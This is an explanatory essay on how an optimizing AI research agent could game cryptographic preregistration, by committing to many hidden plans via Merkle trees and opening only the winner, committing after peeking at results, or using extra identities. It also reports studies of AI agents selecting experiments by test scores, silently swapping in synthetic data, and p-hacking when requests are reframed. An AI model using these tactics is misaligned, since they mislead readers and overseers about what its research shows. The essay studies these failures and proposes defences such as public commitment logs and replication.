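# How an optimizing research agent could game cryptographic preregistration

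## What a cryptographic preregistration proves

Preregistration means writing down a hypothesis, and how it will be tested, before anyone knows the results. Many medical journals publish a clinical trial only if its investigators registered it by the time they enrolled the first patient. Psychologists have adopted preregistration more slowly. *Quantum-resistant timestamping for open science* (Krägeloh, Bartholomew and Medvedev, 2026) cites estimates that about 3% of psychology articles reported a preregistration in 2014–2017 and 7% in 2022. A cryptographic preregistration keeps the plan secret at first. The researcher publishes a short fingerprint of the document, runs the study, and then releases the document so that anyone can check it against the fingerprint.

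AI systems that do research can use the same procedure. An optimizing research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and reports experiments, and whose training or selection rewards some measure of research success, such as the number of predictions it confirms. It need not intend to deceive. Training that rewards confirmed predictions favours any behaviour that produces them, including some that games the preregistration while every fingerprint still matches. The agent can commit to many plans and show only one, look at the results before it commits, word a hypothesis so that any outcome fits, or commit only to experiments whose outcome suits it.

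### Choosing the hypothesis after the results

Most experimental claims rest on a test against a null hypothesis, the claim that the effect under test does not exist. *Using p-values to test a hypothesis*, a textbook chapter by the methodologist Daniël Lakens, compares how ten of his friends and ten of his wife's friends rated the *Lord of the Rings* films. The averages were 8.7 and 7.7. Under the null hypothesis, the two circles of friends like the films equally well, and the one-point gap is due to chance in who answered. The p-value, here 0.02, is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

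Researchers commonly claim an effect when the p-value is below 0.05. This threshold sets the error rate at one in twenty when there is no effect, because the p-values of a test like this one are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. A false confirmation occurs when a researcher reports a committed hypothesis as confirmed although the null hypothesis holds.

The rate of one in twenty depends on the researcher choosing the test without regard to the data. Lakens gives an old example in *Preregistration and Transparency*, another chapter of the same textbook. A two-sided test counts a difference in either direction as evidence, while a one-sided test counts a difference in only one. If the data lean in that direction, the one-sided test halves the p-value. A researcher who gets 0.08 from the two-sided test and then decides that a one-sided test was right all along can report 0.04. If he does this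 whenever the first p-value is between 0.05 and 0.10, his real error rate is 10%.

Choosing the hypothesis afterwards works in the same way. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine studies that claimed to show that people can foresee the future. In one of them, participants guessed which of two curtains hid a picture before the computer had randomly picked its place. Bem used five kinds of picture and rested his main result on the erotic ones, with a p-value of 0.013. That is below 0.05 but above 0.01, the threshold he would have needed if he had divided 0.05 among his five tests. A reader of the article cannot tell whether Bem had predicted an effect for erotic pictures alone, and Lakens plainly doubts that he had.

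According to Lakens, the purpose of preregistration is to let other people judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely it was to refute the prediction if it was wrong and support it if it was right. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) endorses this justification, which Lakens and his colleagues derive from Karl Popper's philosophy of falsification. Some evidence suggests that registration changes what researchers report. Kaplan and Irvin looked at trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, and found statistically significant results in 17 of 30 trials before registration became a requirement and in 2 of 25 afterwards. Lakens, who reports these figures, warns that the correlation does not establish that registration caused the change.

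In 1966, the psychologist David Bakan passed on a colleague's suggestion that researchers mail themselves a letter so that the postmark would prove they had chosen their test in advance. A cryptographic preregistration serves the same purpose, but the researcher cannot swap its contents afterward.

### The protocol, followed through one plan

Suppose an agent is comparing two methods of fine-tuning a language model, A and B, and predicts that A will do better on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Its plan, meaning one hypothesis with the experiment, analysis and decision rule that will test it, might read:

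```
Hypothesis:  A gives higher accuracy than B on the GSM8K test questions.
Experiment:  10 training runs per method, seeds 1-10, same base model.
Analysis:    one-sided Welch t-test on the 20 accuracy scores.
Rule:        refuted if the data reject a lead of 1 point or more (at 0.05);
             otherwise confirmed if p < 0.05;
             otherwise inconclusive.
```

The protocol then runs as follows.

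1. The agent turns the last two entries into a program that takes the twenty scores and returns one of the three verdicts. This is an executable analysis plan. Lakens recommends code because prose leaves gaps: "a t-test" could mean Student's version or Welch's, and many preregistrations never state which result would count against the prediction. He also advises trying the script on simulated data first.
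2. It draws a salt, a random string of 256 bits, and appends it to the plan and code.
3. It puts the whole text through a hash function, commonly SHA-256. Such a function turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same output, and a change of one character gives an entirely different one. In symbols, the commitment is c = H(plan ∥ salt), where ∥ means "followed by".
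4. It publishes c and obtains a timestamp for it, while the plan and salt stay private.
5. It trains the twenty models and runs the committed program on their scores.
6. It opens the commitment by publishing the plan, the code and the salt, along with the data.
7. Anyone who wishes to verify the opening recomputes the hash, compares it with c, checks the timestamp and runs the program again to see whether it returns the reported verdict.

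A timestamp is evidence from a third party or public ledger that a string existed by a given time. The agent cannot supply its own, because whoever holds the key to a private timestamp can backdate it, as *ERC-8412*, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, points out. An online registry such as the Open Science Framework is a third party, but its dates are only as reliable as the platform. Krägeloh and colleagues therefore favour a public ledger that many independent computers copy. The idea is older than Bitcoin. According to the textbook *Bitcoin and Cryptocurrency Technologies*, Haber and Stornetta proposed in 1991 that a timestamping service sign each document together with the time and a pointer to the previous certificate, so that nobody could alter an old entry without breaking the links that follow. Bitcoin works without a trusted service, and its network adds a block of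 entries about every ten minutes.

*prereg*, a free command-line program, automates most of this. Its "freeze" command computes a SHA-256 hash of the plan file, records the hash in the project's version history and sends it to OpenTimestamps, a service that places such hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, usually within a few hours. Its "check" command later reports whether even one byte of the file has changed. *PRML*, one developer's scheme for AI evaluations, hashes a file of nine fields before an evaluation starts. *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* applies this scheme to the pass threshold in Inspect AI, a widely used evaluation framework.

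The delay of a few hours is harmless in a clinical trial but matters more for an agent whose training runs take minutes. If the agent starts a run immediately, its results may predate the block that timestamps its plan. In that case, it has no outside proof that the plan came first, even if it did.

### Binding, hiding and the need for a salt

A commitment must be binding, meaning its author cannot later reveal a different plan that matches it, and hiding, meaning nobody can work out the plan from the published string.

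An agent that wanted to defeat binding would prepare two plans, one predicting that A wins and one predicting that B wins, and search for two salts that give both texts the same hash. It could publish that hash and later reveal whichever plan the results favoured. Such pairs exist because there are infinitely many possible texts and only 2^256 outputs. *What is a cryptographic hash function* (2020) puts the average effort of finding one at about 2^128 hash computations, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion computations a second. An agent that has already published its hash would need about 2^256 computations to find a second plan that matches it. These figures hold for an idealised function that gives an independent random output for each new input. Real functions such as SHA-256 only approximate this, and cryptographers rely on the fact that nobody has found a faster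 attack.

Without the salt, a hash doesn't hide a text that a reader can guess. If someone publishes the unsalted hash of "heads", a reader who suspects a coin toss can hash "heads" and "tails" and see which matches. A short plan written to a template is hardly safer. Suppose a rival knows the template above and considers 20 training methods (380 ordered pairs), 50 test sets, 10 possible numbers of runs and 4 thresholds. A laptop can hash all 760,000 candidate texts in seconds. With a random 256-bit salt, the rival would have to try each candidate with all 2^256 possible salts.

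A public hash can expose a short plan, because a rival can guess the text and check each guess against the hash. Krägeloh and colleagues conclude that a hash on a public ledger poses no security risk because nobody can reconstruct a file from it, which is right for a long document full of unpredictable detail. The freezing procedure of *prereg* hashes the plan file as it stands, so a user who wants secrecy can paste a long random string into the file first.

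### One published string for any number of plans

Commitments are very cheap. Krägeloh and colleagues calculate that a dollar buys more than 4,500 entries on the Algorand blockchain, at the exchange rate of September 2025. An agent can do better still with a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of commitments into one string by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. For four plans with commitments c1 to c4:

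- h12 = H(c1 ∥ c2)
- h34 = H(c3 ∥ c4)
- root = H(h12 ∥ h34)

The agent publishes and timestamps only the root. To open the third plan, it publishes that plan, its salt, c4 and h12. The verifier computes c3 from the plan and salt, combines it with c4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the published root. The other three plans stay secret, and the agent can no longer alter them because any change would change the root.

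Timestamping services use trees legitimately, to pack many people's documents into one block so that each document takes little work to check. Each time the number of plans doubles, the proof for any one plan grows by only one 32-byte string. An agent with 1,024 plans needs ten strings to open one, and an agent with a little over a million needs twenty, or 640 bytes.

The verifier cannot use any of this to count the plans. If the opened plan comes with ten strings, it sits ten levels below the root, but each string could stand for a single plan, another tree containing thousands of plans, or random filler.

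### What a valid opening establishes

Suppose A's runs come out ahead, the program returns "confirmed", the agent opens its commitment, and every check succeeds. The opening proves that this exact text existed by the timestamp and has not changed since. Given the data, a verifier can also confirm that the verdict follows from the committed rule. These checks leave four things unproved.

- How many other plans exist. The agent may hold a commitment to the opposite prediction, under the same root or on a different ledger, and nobody can compel it to open that one. An unopened commitment, one whose plan its author never shows, can stay secret for good. The rules of the Open Science Framework are stricter. In the Center for Open Science's *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study*, the organisation behind the framework explains that every registration there becomes public after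 at most four years, partly so that unwelcome results do not vanish, and that a withdrawal leaves a public notice. Each additional secret plan brings its own chance of a false confirmation.

- What the agent had already seen. A timestamp gives the latest time at which the plan can have come into being. It gives no earliest time for the experiment. The agent could train all twenty models, find A ahead, write the plan, commit to it and then announce the results a day later. This is peeking: seeing results, or data that determine them, before committing to the plan that they are said to test. The records kept by *prereg* include a field for what the author had seen, but the default entry is "nothing run" unless the user declares more or a separate log of results shows more. Its documentation is candid on the point: "a timestamp bounds when something existed, never when work began." It adds that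 nothing can prove the experiment did not come first, which is too strong for experiments that depend on a value from a randomness beacon, a public service that issues unpredictable random values on a fixed schedule.

- Whether the text excludes any outcome. "Method A will affect performance" hashes as well as the plan above does, and so does a program that returns "confirmed" whatever scores it receives. Somebody has to read the decision rule and ask which results would have counted against the hypothesis, though software can take over part of the work where the acceptance criteria are precise enough to check automatically.

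- Why the agent chose this experiment. Perhaps B does better on most other test sets, or overtakes A on larger models, and the agent knows as much from earlier work. It could then write a single precise plan, commit to it before the first run, report the result faithfully and still leave readers with a false idea of which method is better.

From here on, we assume that the agent runs the committed code faithfully on the data the experiment produced. A fabricated file can be timestamped as easily as a genuine one, so we also assume that nobody has fabricated the data.

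## Whether AI research agents select favourable results

Suppose an agent earns one point whenever it opens a commitment and the committed program returns "confirmed". Let q be the share of its hypotheses that are true, w the power of its experiments (the chance that a true hypothesis passes its test) and f the chance that a false one passes. Each opened plan then earns, on average,

q × w + (1 − q) × f

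points. If one hypothesis in ten is true, the power is 80% and false hypotheses pass 5% of the time, this comes to 0.08 + 0.045 = 0.125. The developer hopes that the agent will raise its score by having better ideas. Doubling q to one in five would bring the average to 0.20. So would leaving the ideas as they are and letting f creep up from 5% to a little over 13%. With the better ideas, 80% of the confirmed hypotheses would be true. With the extra false confirmations, only 40% would be, for the same reward.

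Reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, has an agent attempt many tasks and makes its behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the agent happened to look at a pilot result before writing its plan in some attempts, those attempts will tend to score higher, and the agent will learn to look more often. Search has a similar effect without any training, because a system that runs twenty experiments and keeps the one with the best score selects for luck as well as merit.

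However, training can only strengthen behaviour that appears in some attempts, and a developer could remove much of the gain from selecting favourable results by deducting points for every confirmed hypothesis that later failed on fresh data. The argument predicts which way an agent will drift, but how far real agents have drifted has to be measured.

Human researchers have a similar incentive because journals prefer positive results, but each new attempt takes them more time and money. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that the risk depends on the combination of what another experiment costs and how many defensible ways there are to run it. A psychologist has many choices but must recruit and pay participants for each attempt. Machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test sets and standard metrics leave fewer choices. Experiments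 on AI agents allow many choices, and each call takes seconds and costs cents.

To show how much room this leaves, Vaccaro simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number seen beforehand. She ran it on language models in 2,430 specifications, each a different combination of model, prompt, question and other choices. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse. Vaccaro writes about people who use AI models as experimental subjects, but her reasoning also applies to an agent whose experiments consist of training or prompting other models. It applies less well to an agent that has to pay for laboratory materials.

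Reputation also restrains people more than it restrains an agent. A scientist caught hiding failed experiments may permanently lose colleagues' trust. An agent's next run usually starts with a clean record, and whoever deployed it bears the embarrassment. However, a developer can log everything an agent does, which nobody can do with a scientist.

### Two AI scientist systems under controlled conditions

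Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can take a research task from idea to finished paper without human help. They invented a classification problem so that neither system could succeed by recalling published answers. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepts or rejects. A rule combines several conditions, for instance that the row has exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red. The researchers looked for four failures: choosing easy benchmarks, training on test data, reporting only the favourable metric, and selecting experiments by their test results.

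To test how the systems choose benchmarks, the researchers prepared twenty datasets of rising difficulty, replaced their names with random ones, shuffled the list and asked each system to pick four. In some runs, the list also gave the best accuracy supposedly achieved so far on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Easy datasets made up 47% of The AI Scientist v2's choices when it saw these figures and 18% when it didn't, compared with 20% for an even spread. Agent Laboratory took the first four names on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, which is careless but doesn't favour its own results.

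Machine-learning researchers hold back part of their data as a test set, and a system that trains on it will get an inflated score. Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, which limits a system that hasn't trained on the test set to about 80% or 70% accuracy. In twenty runs of each system, they found no case of training on the test data. In seven runs, however, a system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with synthetic data it had made. In three of these, the system reported 100% accuracy, and the finished papers did not always disclose the switch.

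That finding offers little reassurance about newer models. In *CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark that tests causal reasoning through games, a software flaw exposed the hidden name of each scenario to the agents. Thirteen models repeated the name in their final reports in 20% to 62% of trials, and stronger models generally did so more often. Access to the name raised survival in the game by 9 to 28 percentage points.

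To test how agents choose metrics, Luo and colleagues offered them two equally reasonable versions of accuracy. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours, and the researchers added errors that lowered one score or the other. An agent that selected favourable results would report only the higher score. Agent Laboratory instead followed the order of the instructions. When the instructions listed the shape-weighted score first, it reported only that score in all twenty runs, including the ten in which the errors had lowered it. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both scores or substituted its own measure. Luo and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

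Both systems selected by test result. Each runs several candidate experiments and has an internal scoring step that selects which to build on or report. The researchers took five candidates from each of twenty projects, chosen so that their test scores ranked them in the same order as their training and validation scores. Then they reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A scoring step that ignored the test set would have chosen as before. The table gives the share of 200 trials in which each candidate was selected.

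| Rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original test scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original test scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

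The AI Scientist v2 went from never picking the worst candidate to picking it about half the time. The conflict between scores was artificial, so these figures show how strongly test results influence the choice, but are weak evidence of how much this selection inflates the results in an ordinary paper. The designers gave the scoring step access to the test results, and a system built that way selects favourable results without having to learn to do so.

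A reader of the finished paper has little chance of noticing these failures. For each of the four, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects, half of which contained the failure, and asked a language model to identify them. Given only the paper, the model was right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time, though it still wrongly flagged 30% of the clean projects. The share of selective reporting cases it caught rose from 32% to 67%. The researchers had planted some of the flaws by hand, and natural ones may be harder to spot. Opening a commitment lets an auditor read the plan, but not the logs of experiments that the agent left out.

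### How agents respond to a request for significance

Luo and colleagues observed systems doing research, whereas other researchers have asked agents to p-hack, which means trying one analysis after another until the p-value falls below the threshold. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, Asher and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the data from four published political-science studies that had found little or no effect, and pressed them for significant results in increasingly strong terms. According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the agents refused direct requests as scientific misconduct, and their estimates held steady. When the prompt presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, they complied and worked systematically through alternative specifications. The effect grew most where the research design left the most room for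 choosing between analyses.

So the refusal depended on how the request was worded. An agent that learns from a reward for confirmed predictions may never receive a request it could refuse.

Pressure doesn't always push a report towards what the user wants. Balani and Panda collected 480 responses to fixed summaries of results, varying both the results and the instruction. When told to make the strongest positive case it could from a study too small to settle anything, the model misstated the evidence in all 30 responses, but most of them declared a credible null result rather than a positive one. When told to be brutally critical of a genuine effect, the model argued it away in 29 of 30 responses. Another language model graded the responses, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

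Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, separate the estimates an agent produces from the verdict it draws from them. They tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same data. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each carried out the whole study 20 times. Claude Code estimated the effect in about 53 ways per run and Codex in about 18, compared with about 16 for a sample of the human teams. With neutral instructions, Claude Code judged the hypothesis supported in 2 of its 20 runs and Codex in 3.

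The researchers then told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference within the margin of error, but its supportive verdicts rose from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20. Codex changed little on either measure and ended with 5 supportive verdicts. A milder prompt, which only told the agent that it believed in the hypothesis, produced no clear change in either agent.

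Every run began with a written plan, but nothing held the agent to it. Claude Code's plans implied about 20 specifications per run, and it ran 2.6 times as many. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal of its verdicts mainly to missing decision rules: under the confirmatory prompt, 12 of its 20 plans stated no criterion for a verdict, and at least 10 of those 12 runs found support. Their own counts suggest that missing rules are only part of the explanation. Since 18 of the 20 runs found support, at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have done so, whereas none of the 11 runs with a rule did under neutral instructions. Only 2 of the 20 conclusions under the confirmatory prompt quoted a rule from the plan. An executable plan, as described earlier, would have exposed any run in which the agent ignored its own rule, but not one in which it wrote a lenient rule.

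The experiment is limited as evidence about optimizing agents because Claude Code was told to select supportive results, and nothing suggests that it would have done so otherwise. A deployment at Meta comes closer to ordinary conditions. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, by Daley, Gorbachev and other engineers at the company (2026), describes an agent that helps staff with A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users. In "a number of sessions" the agent recommended p-hacking, for example by dropping the days with unfavourable readings. Some users had invited this. One asked whether the result was significant in any seven-day period, and another wanted a valid reason for removing a particular date.

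Daley and colleagues don't say how many sessions were affected, so their account shows that the behaviour happens in real work but not how often. Fixed, vetted code computed every number the agent reported, so choosing which procedures to run was enough to produce the behaviour. Each extra comparison took seconds, rather than the hours an analyst once needed. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or dates, exclusions added afterwards, and experiments that someone extended after seeing the results.

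### How a stated threshold changes the verdict

Agents also report nonexistent effects without being pressed to. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents simulated monthly investment returns and eight series that might predict them. Each agent had to build a forecasting model and say whether it would beat the historical average. In the 110 samples where nothing predicted the returns, the agents claimed their model would beat the average in 16% to 44% of cases, while a standard regression test, corrected for the number of predictors, found a signal in 8%. The agents accepted weaker evidence than a conventional test requires, though they broke no rule, since nobody had told them how much evidence they needed.

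Liu then added one sentence to the instructions for three of the agents, telling them to claim a win only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every specification they had tried.

| Agent | False claims, no rule | False claims, 5% rule | Real signals found, no rule | Real signals found, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
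| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The last two columns come from 80 samples with a weak but real predictor. The two GPT models became so cautious that they missed nearly all of these signals, whereas a regression test with a 1% false-positive rate would have found about 25% of them. Even so, it is encouraging that an unenforced sentence removed almost all the false claims, although these agents had nothing to gain from a positive answer. They were also easy to sway. In a separate experiment, Terra reached a positive conclusion in 87% of samples when told that earlier research had found a genuine signal, and in 34% when told that success was very unlikely.

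### No direct test of agents that must preregister

No published experiment appears to have required an agent to commit to its own plans, rewarded it for confirmed ones, and left it free to exploit the loopholes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists preregistration of the main comparison among the checks that these systems most often omit. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that AI scientists register every hypothesis in a machine-readable repository before any simulation or automated laboratory test begins. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers preregister for a later language model.

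The closest thing to a test comes from brain imaging. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a question into an analysis plan, and software hashes and locks the plan before anything reads the outcome data. Fixed code then runs the analysis and applies up to five checks, covering the number of tests tried, differences between scanning sites, sample size, sensitivity to analytic choices, and replication in a second group of people. The model can suggest follow-up analyses but can't determine what counts as a finding.

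Wei and colleagues tested CONFIRM on 489 claims, 150 of which they had deliberately spoiled, for example by picking one significant result out of many tests. CONFIRM accepted at most 3% of the spoiled claims, while the methods they compared it with, including language model judges, accepted 23% to 38%. It also rejected many sound claims, accepting at most 61% of those that the literature supports.

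Each claim in this benchmark came with its plan already written, so the agent could not game a preregistration of its own. The results show that fixed checks are a better filter than a language model's judgement, but they do not show what an agent would do if it wrote the plans itself. To test that, someone could use simulated data with a known answer, as Liu did, reward the agent for each confirmed commitment, and count the false confirmations.

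## Committing to many plans and opening only the one that worked

An agent that needs a confirmed prediction about methods A and B can write twenty plans. It commits to all of them, runs the experiments and opens a plan whose program returned "confirmed". The hash matches, the timestamp is older than the results, and the committed program gives the reported verdict. The other nineteen commitments stay closed, and a reader of the paper has no reason to suspect they exist.

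Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, called this practice overissuing. A researcher registers many experiments with very similar conditions and reports only the successful ones. Reviewers and editors seldom notice because they don't know what else the researcher has registered. Yamada thought well-funded laboratories were best placed to do this because they can pay for the discarded experiments. An agent that runs experiments for cents apiece doesn't need that funding. Overissuing is also less risky than inventing data, which is punishable misconduct, because it only takes ordinary research habits a little further.

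The nearest evidence on how people behave comes from *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (van den Akker et al., 2023), which compared 459 preregistrations with the articles that followed. In 52% of the studies, the article left out at least one registered hypothesis. In 57% it included an unregistered hypothesis, and in 18% a hypothesis had changed direction. Replication studies deviated less often than original ones. The researchers expected added and altered hypotheses to be statistically significant more often than the rest, but did not find sufficient evidence of this. For omitted hypotheses, which matter most here, the sample was probably too small to test for a link with significance. The study therefore shows that registered hypotheses often disappear, but can't establish whether they disappear because they failed. The researchers could identify omissions because they could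 read the preregistrations, which is impossible when a commitment stays closed.

Registering many plans can be legitimate. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) mentions a research project that registered ten additional plans, 368 pages in all, to study new outcomes in follow-up papers. It becomes a problem when the agent can see the results before choosing which plans to reveal.

### How the plans can differ

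The simplest way for an agent to produce many plans is to change one detail at a time. The preregistration template that Vaccaro proposes for experiments on AI agents has fields for the exact model, any reduction in its numerical precision, and the complete text of every prompt, including the examples it contains. Filling in these fields stops a researcher from changing them later, but an agent could still commit to twenty plans that each fill them in precisely and differ only in the wording of the prompt.

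Opposite predictions take even less work because the agent can test both on the same data. One plan predicts that method A will beat method B, and the other predicts the reverse. If the methods are equally good, the chance of a false confirmation doubles from 5% to 10%. If one method is better, the agent can open the matching plan and appear to have predicted the direction.

The agent can extend this to a set of predictions that covers every outcome. Suppose it compares A and B on ten test sets and predicts the winner on each. Ignoring ties, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists of winners. The agent commits to all of them under one Merkle root, runs the ten comparisons once, and opens the list that matches the results. A single random guess would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, so the opened list looks like remarkable insight.

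An agent can also commit to a single plan and run it repeatedly until it succeeds, which Yamada calls infinite re-experimenting. A plan that asks for "ten training runs per method" allows this, because the agent can train a full set of models, discard it and train another. Our earlier example mostly prevents this by naming seeds 1–10, although training on graphics processors can give slightly different results even with the same seed. The agent could get around the restriction by committing to separate plans for seeds 11–20, 21–30 and so on.

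Finally, the agent can spread its plans over several identities. If it signs each commitment with a different cryptographic key, each key has a record of one plan, one experiment and one honest opening.

### How quickly the odds rise

Suppose an agent commits to m plans whose hypotheses are all false. Each has a chance α of passing its test, and the results are independent. The chance that a given plan fails is 1 − α, so the chance that all of them fail is (1 − α)^m. The chance of at least one false confirmation is therefore

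1 − (1 − α)^m.

At α = 0.05, this comes to 64% for 20 plans and 95% for 59. At α = 0.001, the agent needs about 2,995 plans to reach 95%. In general, reaching 95% takes about 3/α plans, so a threshold fifty times stricter requires about fifty times as many experiments. That is a serious obstacle if each experiment means training twenty models, since 2,995 plans would take 59,900 training runs, but a much smaller one if each experiment is a few calls to an existing model.

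Correlation between the plans usually lowers these figures. Twenty plans that analyse the same data in almost the same way will tend to pass or fail together. If their test statistics follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the chance that at least one passes falls from 64% to 34%. At a correlation of 0.9 it is about 14%, and if the plans are identical it is 5%, as for a single plan. Opposite predictions raise the chance slightly. They can't both pass, so their chances add up to 10%, compared with 9.75% for two independent plans. An agent that learns from its rewards would therefore come to favour plans that differ in substance, or fresh data for each attempt.

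Hiding the failed plans misleads readers more when the plans test the same hypothesis. In the earlier example, one hypothesis in ten is true, and true hypotheses pass 80% of the time and false ones 5%. If the agent tests each hypothesis once and opens every plan that passes, 64% of the confirmed hypotheses are true, whether or not it also reveals the failures. If it makes ten independent attempts at each hypothesis, a false one has a 40% chance of passing at least once and a true one almost always does, so only 22% of the confirmed hypotheses are true.

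Hiding failures also hides how well the agent chooses its hypotheses. If only one in a thousand of its hypotheses were true, fewer than 2% of the ones it confirmed would be true, even if it tested each one only once. A complete record would reveal this, because about 5% of its plans would pass, compared with 12.5% for the agent with better hypotheses. But if both agents open only the plans that passed, their records look equally perfect.

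### Why the number of plans matters so much

A reader can't adjust for hidden plans without knowing m, the number of plans committed, which the protocol keeps secret. Counting the published strings doesn't even give an upper limit on m, since any of them may be a Merkle root, which can commit to many plans at once.

Readers could restore an upper limit on the number of plans by rejecting any opening that relies on a path through a hash tree. Each published string would then have to be the hash of one plan and its salt, and because the commitment is binding, the agent could open it in only one way. The limit would not cover strings the agent has published under other keys or on other ledgers.

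Readers who know m can easily correct for it with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. (Bem's main result would have failed this correction, with the threshold divided by five.) The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so if m null plans are each tested at α/m, the chance of at least one false positive is at most α, however the plans are correlated.

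A stricter threshold requires a larger sample. For a one-sided test of an average, the required sample is proportional to (z₁ + z₂)², where z₁ is the number of standard errors by which a result must exceed zero to pass, and z₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80%. At a threshold of 0.05, z₁ is 1.64 and the square is about 6.2. With 1,000 plans, the threshold drops to 0.00005, z₁ rises to 3.89 and the square rises to 22.4, so the required sample is 3.6 times as large.

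| Number of plans | Bonferroni threshold | Sample needed, compared with one plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 3.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000005 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 6.2 |

In the fine-tuning example, the correction would raise the number of training runs per method from ten to roughly 36. Without it, an agent with a thousand independent null plans is practically certain to get at least one false confirmation.

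Readers who can't find out m, the number of plans the agent committed to, could assume that it is a million and demand a p-value below 0.00000005 from everyone. Honest agents would then have to run experiments six times as large as they need. The strict threshold also wouldn't stop an agent from committing to opposite predictions and opening only the correct one. If there is a real difference between the methods, the correct prediction will pass any threshold given enough data, and the reader's only mistake will be to believe that the agent foresaw the result.

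Yamada suggests a remedy that doesn't require knowing how many plans were registered: readers should wait for several preregistered replications before believing a registered result. Journals could send the protocol to outside laboratories that have no stake in the answer, without naming the original researchers. This would be much easier with an executable plan, which anyone with the hardware can run on new seeds. A false confirmation picked from a thousand plans has only a 5% chance of passing the rerun, the same as any other null plan. Yamada admits that funding the replications is a problem. An agent's developer would also have to withhold the reward until the rerun is complete, or the agent would have no reason to care whether the result replicates.

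### Public logs and accountable identities

The most direct way to reveal m is to require agents to publish every commitment in a public append-only log. The operator adds each new entry to a hash tree and regularly signs the root. Anyone who has kept an old root can check that the current tree still contains all the earlier entries, so the operator can't delete one without being detected. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose website certificates issued without the owner's knowledge. An operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so outsiders have to compare the roots they receive.

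A log of commitments would let readers count every plan an agent has registered under one identity, even while the plans stay secret. This works only if readers reject any plan missing from the log and the agent can't obtain a second identity. The second condition is much harder to ensure. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, point out that a cheat can generate a new signing key for each attempt. A server can check that a key belongs to a claimed identity, but that doesn't stop one party from having several identities. They leave this problem to whoever deploys the system. They intend it for a group of institutions that test video models, where each institution joins by invitation and runs a single node.

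It is not obvious what should count as one identity for an AI agent, because a developer can start a thousand copies of the same agent, give them all the same question and publish only the papers of those that succeed. Even if each copy commits to a single plan and opens it honestly, the developer has committed to more plans than it publishes. The log should therefore count commitments by the organisation that runs the agents, since that organisation selects among them and can answer for the result.

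Correcting for every registered plan may seem harsh on a large laboratory with hundreds of unrelated projects. If the laboratory registered 100,000 plans a year, each experiment would need 5.3 times the usual sample. Laboratories with cheap experiments could afford the larger samples, but those that run clinical trials could not. Readers could instead correct only for plans that address the same question, but they can't identify those plans until someone opens them.

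### One commitment per agreed name

Karamuk and colleagues designed a narrower protocol, NoCherry, for audits of private data. Suppose a company keeps an AI benchmark's questions secret so that nobody can train on them. It discloses a sample to show that the questions are good, but outsiders can't tell whether it picked the sample at random or left out the flawed ones. NoCherry takes the choice of sample away from the company.

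1. The company hashes each question with its own random salt.
2. It signs a commitment that contains the list of hashes, their number, the share it will reveal and a name, which consists of its public key, the title of a series and a number within that series. The commitment also states the current round of a randomness beacon that publishes a new value every three seconds.
3. It sends the commitment to several servers run by independent operators. A server accepts only if the beacon value two rounds later does not yet exist, with a one-second margin for error in its clock.
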